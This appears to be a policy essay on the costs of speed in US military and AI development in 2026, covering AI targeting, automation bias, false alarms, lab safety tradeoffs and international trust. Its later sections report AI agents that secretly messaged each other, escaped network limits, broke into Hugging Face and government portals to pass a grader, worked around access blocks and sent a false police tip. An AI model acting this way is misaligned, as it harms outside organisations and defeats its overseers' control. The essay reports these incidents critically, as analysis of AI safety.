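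Ukraine's experience supports quick updates for cheap weapons whose failures are obvious, but gives less support to letting software choose targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone companies were reluctant to automate the final strike because of the risk to bystanders. One company said automatic targeting caught less than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures from 2024 for Maven, the main American targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as poor weather. The software has surely improved since then, but nobody outside the Pentagon knows by how much.

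### Fewer people to find the faults

Fast software teams test heavily, mostly with automated tests. The Pentagon has been trying to go faster with fewer independent testers. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplication.

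The services still have their own testers, who may do the job well. But they belong to organizations that want the weapon to pass, and Hegseth's memo tells them to treat testing as a possible obstacle. Trump's June memorandum requires rigorous testing but, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that pressure to adopt AI can make an institution less tolerant of deep evaluation. An official whose performance review depends on meeting a 30-day deadline has little reason to report a problem just before it.

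### What does a faster decision loop achieve?

Military arguments for speed usually go back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential strategist. In the 1970s he began to describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A pilot who gets through the loop faster than his opponent keeps changing the situation, so the opponent is always acting on out-of-date information.

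The idea is prominent in current plans. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises to use AI to improve the loop and to "accelerate the kill chain". During the war on Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer who wrote a long study of Boyd's thought, argued that people who reduce it to speed have misread it. Boyd cared most about orientation, which is how people make sense of what they see, given their training, culture and earlier experience. If a commander has the wrong picture of the enemy, a faster loop lets him act on it more often. The Air Force document does mention better orientation, but orientation is much harder to measure than the minutes between spotting a target and hitting it.

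Speed at one level of war may also do little at another. A dogfight lasts minutes, but governments may take months to work out what an enemy will concede. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month of the war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

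One war cannot prove that speed doesn't matter. A slower campaign might have gone worse, and destroying launchers quickly presumably saved some American and Israeli lives. But the United States made decisions far faster than Iran and still did not get the result it wanted.

### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Officials often answer worries about AI in war by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review protects people only if the reviewer would notice a bad recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, makes reviewers less likely to notice.

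In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that pointed out most events but occasionally missed one. Students with the computer responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it missed, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

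Experts also follow wrong advice from automated systems. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among the least experienced and 45 percent among the most experienced. A 2012 review of medical decision aids by Kate Goddard and colleagues found a much smaller average effect, with wrong advice raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The size of the bias evidently depends heavily on the task.

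Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and people who knew more were less prone to this. Giving three million military and civilian staff a chatbot could teach many of them just enough about AI to trust it too much, unless training teaches them more.

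These were members of the public in an online survey, and none of the other experiments involved combat either. But the same kind of error has killed people in war. In 2003 the American Patriot air defense system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew accepted the identification and fired, killing both men in the jet. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

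Crews sometimes make mistakes even when their computers are correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards them. Removing the computer would not have helped. The crew had very little time, and another minute or two might have prevented the mistake.

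### The school in Minab

The war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. That is at least one target every 86 seconds on average, though many teams worked at once.

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested how, including which munitions to use. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes and uses language models such as Anthropic's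 Claude to scan and summarize documents.

On that first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reported. Trump at first blamed Iran.

Press accounts of the cause have changed. In March, a person familiar with a preliminary inquiry said Central Command had used outdated target coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people, not AI. They thought the site had probably been on a list of Revolutionary Guard targets that analysts had compiled over many years. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images,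 and public information that a school was there.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review were also citing AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which they listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline overstates this by naming only AI. The Decoder adds, from other press reports, that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. These accounts can all be true, since some people may have failed to update a database and others may later have trusted a system that relied on it.

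Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike.

Nobody has established publicly whether Maven recommended the school or processed a target that was already on the list, whether Claude handled any document about it, or how long the last reviewer spent looking. The error was years old, so haste on the day cannot have caused it, but haste might explain why nobody caught it. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look over such targets in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for a computer to compare old and new images if something seems odd. With a thousand targets to check, they may not have had time to find anything odd, though more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look again.

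AI might have prevented the strike by automatically checking every target against public maps and business listings and flagging the school for a person to examine. Some targeting experts support such checks, according to The Decoder. Catching such mistakes is a good reason to adopt AI quickly for checking targets, but not to shorten the time between choosing a target and firing.

Better checking can also be accompanied by more mistakes if the number of strikes rises enough. Suppose a force hits 300 targets and 2 percent of them, or six, are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000, the mistakes rise to ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the additional 700 strikes achieved, which the error rate does not measure.

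The correction has also been very slow compared with the strikes. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, KEYT reported. CNN reported that the Pentagon put off part of the inquiry, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame, and lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them on November 26.

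Meanwhile, in March, the Pentagon made Maven a permanent program. Brian Hudson objects in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. The military may have fixed faults in private, but a software company that took nine months to explain a failure, and used the same system thousands more times in the meantime, would not be following the method that made frequent releases safe. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who or what had made the decision.

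### Less time to correct a false alarm

A mistake like Minab kills people on one side and may go uncorrected for months. A false warning of attack can start a war within minutes, and how fast each side decides then affects how fast the other does.

False warnings of missile attack have happened before. In November 1979, computers at the American air defense headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training scenario onto the live system. Officers took about six minutes to check directly with satellites and radars, and found nothing. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated that five American missiles were coming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would be much larger, so he reported a malfunction. He could not be sure until enough time had passed for ground radars to detect any missiles.

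A simple model shows why the minutes matter. If people identify a false alarm at a constant rate, taking *m* minutes on average, the chance that they still haven't identified it after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*). The table gives this chance for two checking speeds.

| Time before a commander must act | Checking takes 5 minutes on average | Checking takes 1 minute on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% | Almost zero |
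| 5 minutes | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 minute | 82% | 37% |

If AI makes checking an alarm five times faster and the commander still has five minutes to decide, the risk of acting on a false alarm falls from 37 percent to less than 1 percent. If AI also makes weapons so fast that the commander has only one minute, the risk returns to 37 percent. If it speeds up the weapons but not the checking, the risk rises to 82 percent. Some checks will stay slow even with better software, because radar cannot detect a missile until it comes over the horizon.

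A government can give its own commanders better tools for checking, but how long they have to check depends largely on its rival's weapons.

Automated systems can trigger one another, as they did in the stock market on May 6, 2010, when trading programs helped push American share prices down by nearly a tenth within minutes. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, used this case to warn of a "flash war" between autonomous weapons, and pointed out that no body like the exchange has the power to stop both sides in a war.

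In 2020, RAND researchers led by Yuna Wong described a wargame in which the United States and its Asian allies faced China and both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was a single game, it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often it would.

Simulations suggest that language models could also escalate conflicts unpredictably. When Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run imaginary countries, all five sometimes did so. Those models are now old, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London found similar behavior in newer ones in 2026. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of his simulated crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

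No government is known to have put a language model in charge of a nuclear crisis, and models may act differently when a scenario is recognizably a game. The more realistic risk is that a model advises a tired official who has four minutes to decide. Time pressure could make the model's advice more aggressive and leave the official less able to question it.

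## What does speed cost in control over the AI itself?

Time pressure can make an AI company lose control of its own models, just as it can make a commander lose control of a crisis. A state gains little from a lead in systems that do not do what it wants. OpenAI and Anthropic lost control on a small scale in 2026, when their AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) got into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to.

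### Why competition could cut into safety work

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for misbehavior adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. A rival that skips this monitoring can do about a fifth more work with the same chips.

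Suppose another month of testing has a 2 percent chance of preventing an accident that would cost the company $5 billion. The month is then worth $100 million to the company. If the company has no close rival, its customers will wait and the delay might cost $50 million, so the company tests. If a rival has just released a similar model, some customers will leave and the delay might cost $300 million, so the company skips the extra month. But if the accident would also cost everyone else $20 billion, the month of testing is worth $500 million in total.

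Competition can also push companies to improve control over their AI, because customers dislike an agent that lies about what it has done or deletes the wrong files. It does least to reduce dangers that customers never see, such as what a model does on the company's own computers before release.

### Has competition reduced safety work?

The clearest evidence is in the companies' own policies. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable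 protection. Both companies gave their rivals' conduct as a reason for promising less, though this does not prove that either tested any particular model less.

The best evidence on testing time comes from insiders. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to release quickly, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient, and both explanations could be true.

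Elsewhere, critics only suspect haste. When OpenAI downgraded the risk of persuasion in its safety framework, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether it was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had led safety or alignment teams, but gives no reasons for their departures. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit that autumn because, he said, the company's culture was "broken". That complaint isn't necessarily about speed, and OpenAI replied that it slows down when it needs to.

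After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month safety study ends up as out of date as a six-month study used to be. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence outsiders can't check the most important finding.

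### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began with research models that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during training in May and June, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how much it mattered. They repaired the affected system and restarted tests of the models' hacking ability, and by July 8 the agents were online and exchanging messages again.

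Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for ways to pass their test. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from July 9 to 13. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal passwords and keys, a database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had reached its users.

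Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and its investigators didn't connect the two until the next day. By then the agents had also gained control of one of OpenAI's research computing clusters.

Most of the agents already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the grader would require more, so their break-in added nothing to their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that should have given up tried riskier and riskier methods. A few recognized what was happening and refused to take part.

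OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, tasks with no safe way to quit, slow handling of early warnings, and internal tests that lacked the safeguards its customers get. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring it had in place by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

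OpenAI did not name haste or competition as a cause. An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, noted that OpenAI was preparing for a possible trillion-dollar stock-market listing while China's Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3. Restarting the tests before anyone understood the May warning looks hasty, and leaving the monitoring off saved computing power. But a company with no rivals could have made both mistakes, so haste is only a suspected cause.

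### Government websites

An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It did less damage, but the government took much longer to find out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to July 18, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), though ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) puts it in June. OpenAI told the government on September 10, at least seven weeks after the breach, by writing to a department's general email address.

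The agent had been looking up spending on medicines. When the portal blocked its access to some data, it got in without permission. It reached no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data it did reach "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal, moved the data and opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing.

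The Australian government was slow too. Officials were not confident that they understood the breach until a technical briefing on September 22, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government. In November, Australia announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

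On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents found keys for requesting Department of Education data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Both agencies said they had found no harm. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

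Anthropic had similar trouble. Axios reported in August that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests in which staff had accidentally left them connected to the internet. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

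METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI post. Anthropic's larger share may only mean that it published more, so nobody can use these disclosures to rank the companies.

The known harm from these incidents is small. But the agents caused trouble without being brilliant or hostile, and in several cases the companies took weeks to notice or to tell the people affected. If a foreign government found an American company's agent in its health ministry's computer systems at a tense time, it might well suspect that someone had sent it.

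### What the pauses cost, and what they bought

OpenAI slowed down several times between July and October.

| When | What OpenAI did | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold on August 26 |
| August 7 | Slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | 27 days until release on September 3 |
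| Late September | Paused training of its latest models again | No end date announced |
| September 28 | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | One version; outside testers had its successor by December 1 |

OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its safety policy had committed it to pause once a model reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

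Competition did not stop OpenAI from pausing, even though Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Competition may still have affected how long the pause lasted. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last depends on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

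The extra monitoring helped. On September 20 another agent in training got around its network limits and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. In July the alarm came more than a week after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. Staff still took two and a half hours to end the September run. OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts is to pause after 30 minutes unless staff can show the alarm is false, but the rule may not have applied because OpenAI considered this incident less severe.

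OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a leading company will give up a release for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and more inclined to press ahead without permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). These faults would also have driven customers away, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger its customers could not see.

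### Mutually assured deregulation

In September, when asked about slowing down, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He does not dispute that security comes first, but he argues that the sacrifice fails to deliver security because it rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and a safer country.

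On the first promise, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months. On Epoch's index, though, the number of months by which Chinese models trail did not steadily shrink, so the United States has kept a short lead by continually renewing it. Abiri is right that the lead is short but wrong to suggest that it has disappeared.

Most of Abiri's research evidence on the second point comes from environmental rules. A 2017 review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which supports the claim that good rules cost companies little, but not that they speed companies up. Abiri also writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", and Tesla did earn a great deal by selling emission credits to other carmakers. But those standards created a market for electric cars, and a rule requiring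 a month of safety tests creates no comparable market for the model being tested.

Abiri divides the third promise into three periods, a scheme he takes from testimony that Dario Amodei gave to the Senate in 2023.

He expects cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, and thinks only regulation can hold them back. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. American law can do little about a Chinese model that a criminal has already downloaded, but it could make reselling access harder, for example by requiring companies to check who their customers are.

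**In the medium term**, Abiri fears that AI will guide small groups through making biological weapons. His case is strong here because some of the most useful safeguards don't target AI. A company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences regardless of which country's model the customer used, and this doesn't delay any AI developer. The White House asked for such screening in its AI Action Plan, so a government can want speed and still keep this safeguard.

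He warns that, in the long term, countries will race to deploy AI that they cannot control. The incidents of 2026 support this, since the agents that escaped control belonged to the leading companies. But restoring the pre-release tests that governments used to want would not have prevented the worst incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Neither those tests nor the voluntary review that Trump set up in June would have covered the model that drove the attack, because it was never going to be released. To prevent such an accident, rules would have to cover what companies do with their models internally.

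Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" argues that each country's rush to develop AI leaves all of them exposed. "Mutually" is the least supported part of the title, because China's government still reviews models before public release and so has not simply copied American deregulation. By deregulating, the United States would give up some of its own protection whether or not China did the same.

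### Does faster AI help cyber defense?

Advocates of speed can reply that defenders with better models will fix software flaws before attackers find them, and the number of flaws recorded and fixed in 2026 supports them. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year.

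Attackers have kept up, however. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws they exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. The number exploited has therefore roughly doubled, to about 1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 if the previous year's total was under 50,000.

AI finds software flaws faster than maintainers fix them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That puts the share marked as fixed at only about 4 percent, though maintainers may have repaired others without anyone updating the list.

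Suppose defenders find 5,000 flaws, maintainers fix 500 a month, and attackers' models can find the same flaws after seven months. By then, 1,500 flaws would still be open. If maintainers could fix 800 a month, they would have fixed them all by then. A newer model that found another 5,000 flaws would mostly add to the queue unless it also wrote and tested the repairs.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, which let them look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable model. This head start for defenders is a good reason to build such models before hostile states do, but it lasts only if the developer holds back the general release and keeps spies from stealing the model in the meantime.

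Access may matter more to defenders than having the newest model. Limits on the frontier models led Hugging Face to use GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to deal with the attack by OpenAI's models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. Safeguards that stop criminals from using a model for hacking can also hinder a security team studying an attack. A government could fix this by arranging access for trusted defenders, which wouldn't require training a better model.

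The British agency's November report also gives more support to fast adoption than to fast development. The agency found "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but said these were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar attacks. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. A hospital that takes a year to install a fix stays exposed for that year, however quickly somebody's AI found the flaw.

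## Are trust and predictability strategic assets?

Critics of the move-fast doctrine say that being predictable and trusted protects a state better than being first. It is hard to show how much trust improves security, so their claim needs as much testing as the case for speed. Predictability is how well others can foresee what a state, company or AI system will do, and it isn't the same as trust. By late August 1939, most European governments could foresee that Hitler would attack Poland, but they did not trust him.

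### How a rival comes to believe a promise

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd says that one state trusts another if it thinks the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. In game theory terms, it believes its rival is in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The rival can't prove this by promising to cooperate, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

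The rival can instead send a costly signal, a gesture that a greedy state would not find worthwhile. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and a mutual race is worth 2, but a greedy state would get 5 from racing alone. Giving up a capability that is mainly useful for exploiting others lowers a peaceful state's payoff by 1 and a greedy state's by 4. If the gesture persuades the other side to hold back, the peaceful state ends up with 3 instead of 2, and the greedy one with 1 instead of 2. Only the peaceful state gains from the gesture, so the other side has reason to believe it. If both kinds of state lost just 1, a greedy state would make the gesture too, and the other side could not tell them apart.

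Mikhail Gorbachev's early gestures failed this test. When he stopped nuclear tests in 1985, American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of them. His later gestures gave up more military strength. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles to the Americans' 846 and let inspectors watch. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut half a million troops and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader who meant to invade West Germany would have needed those tanks. Kydd thinks such steps persuaded Western leaders that the Soviet Union had changed. Other scholars put more weight on the failing Soviet economy, which might have forced any leader to make cuts.

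In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise about military AI, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither wanted a machine to make that decision, so neither gave anything up. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, so a government that planned to cheat could have made the same promise. The statement also doesn't cover AI that warns of an attack or advises the person who decides, which armed forces are more likely to want. Still, officials in both countries can cite it against a colleague who proposes automating a launch.

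### Hotlines and incident notices

Some arrangements, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, help rivals even when they don't trust each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain that American carrier aircraft had taken off in the Mediterranean to help an American ship that Israel had attacked, so Soviet commanders didn't have to guess the aircraft's purpose.

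In 1971 the superpowers also promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 they promised to give notice of long-range missile launches. These notices can fail too. Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket before launching it in January 1995, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike.

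China has been less willing to use such links. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between defense chiefs. Chinese officials have compared crisis hotlines to seat belts for a reckless driver, because they suspect the United States would patrol closer to China if it felt safer doing so. That objection is at least coherent, since a government that relies on fear of an accident to keep its rival away will not want to make accidents less likely.

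Rival states have very little on which to build trust over military AI. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of NSPM-11, notes that governments know little about how their competitors use military AI and have no stable channels for reporting incidents. OpenAI took at least seven weeks to tell Australia, a US ally, about an agent in the country's Medicare portal. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours that it was a malfunction, and how to block it.

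University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that the two countries could cooperate on such incidents without trusting each other, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Both would suffer if an attack spread through software they share. That seems right, though Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe a notice that an incident was accidental. Several honest notices about minor incidents would make a notice about a serious one easier to believe.

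### Do allies and customers leave an unreliable supplier?

There is decent statistical evidence that reliability matters to allies. In 2012 Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues found that states were more likely to form alliances with partners that had honored past ones. Governments can also change suppliers when they lose confidence in them. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and Portugal's defense minister said that the predictability of allies would affect whether his country bought American F-35 fighters. Later that year, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product after the United States sanctioned court officials.

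A customer may distrust its supplier and still buy from it for decades. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October 2025, months after Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland from it by force. Denmark had few good alternatives because it already flew the plane and no European company made an equivalent.

American AI companies could face the same doubts. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were under export controls covering everywhere outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. Anthropic disabled access to both models worldwide, according to a Fudan University analysis that draws on American press reports. The Commerce Department was reportedly worried about Chinese and Russian military users, but the letter made no exception for allies. Anthropic had publicly released a newer Fable model by November.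 Even so, a foreign ministry that builds its systems on an American model now has to consider that the US government could suddenly cut off its access.

Many governments are paying for their own AI, but this is weak evidence that they distrust the United States, because they also want jobs, prestige and models that handle their languages well. The French armed forces, for example, have an agreement with the French company Mistral, but France has tried since the 1960s to avoid depending on American weapons.

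Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative for countries that can't build their own. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, and developers have made over 180,000 variants of them, according to Graylin. Chinese models are far cheaper than American ones, and they tend to be smaller, so an office can run them on its own machines. Singapore's national AI program switched from Meta's Llama to Qwen for one of its regional models in 2025, reportedly because Qwen handled Southeast Asian languages better.

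Trust in China explains little of the success of Chinese open-weight models. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union. But open weights make trust in the supplier less necessary. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not send its data to China, and Beijing cannot revoke its access to the model. The ministry still has to worry about hidden flaws or political bias in the model.

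A model that is ten times cheaper would win customers even if the United States were perfectly reliable, so its sales don't show how much American unreliability drives customers away. Better evidence would be customers who pay more, or accept a weaker product, to avoid depending on the United States. The court in The Hague is one such customer, but there is little sign so far of customers leaving in large numbers.

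### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest case of a government and an AI supplier losing trust in each other. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

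That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do.

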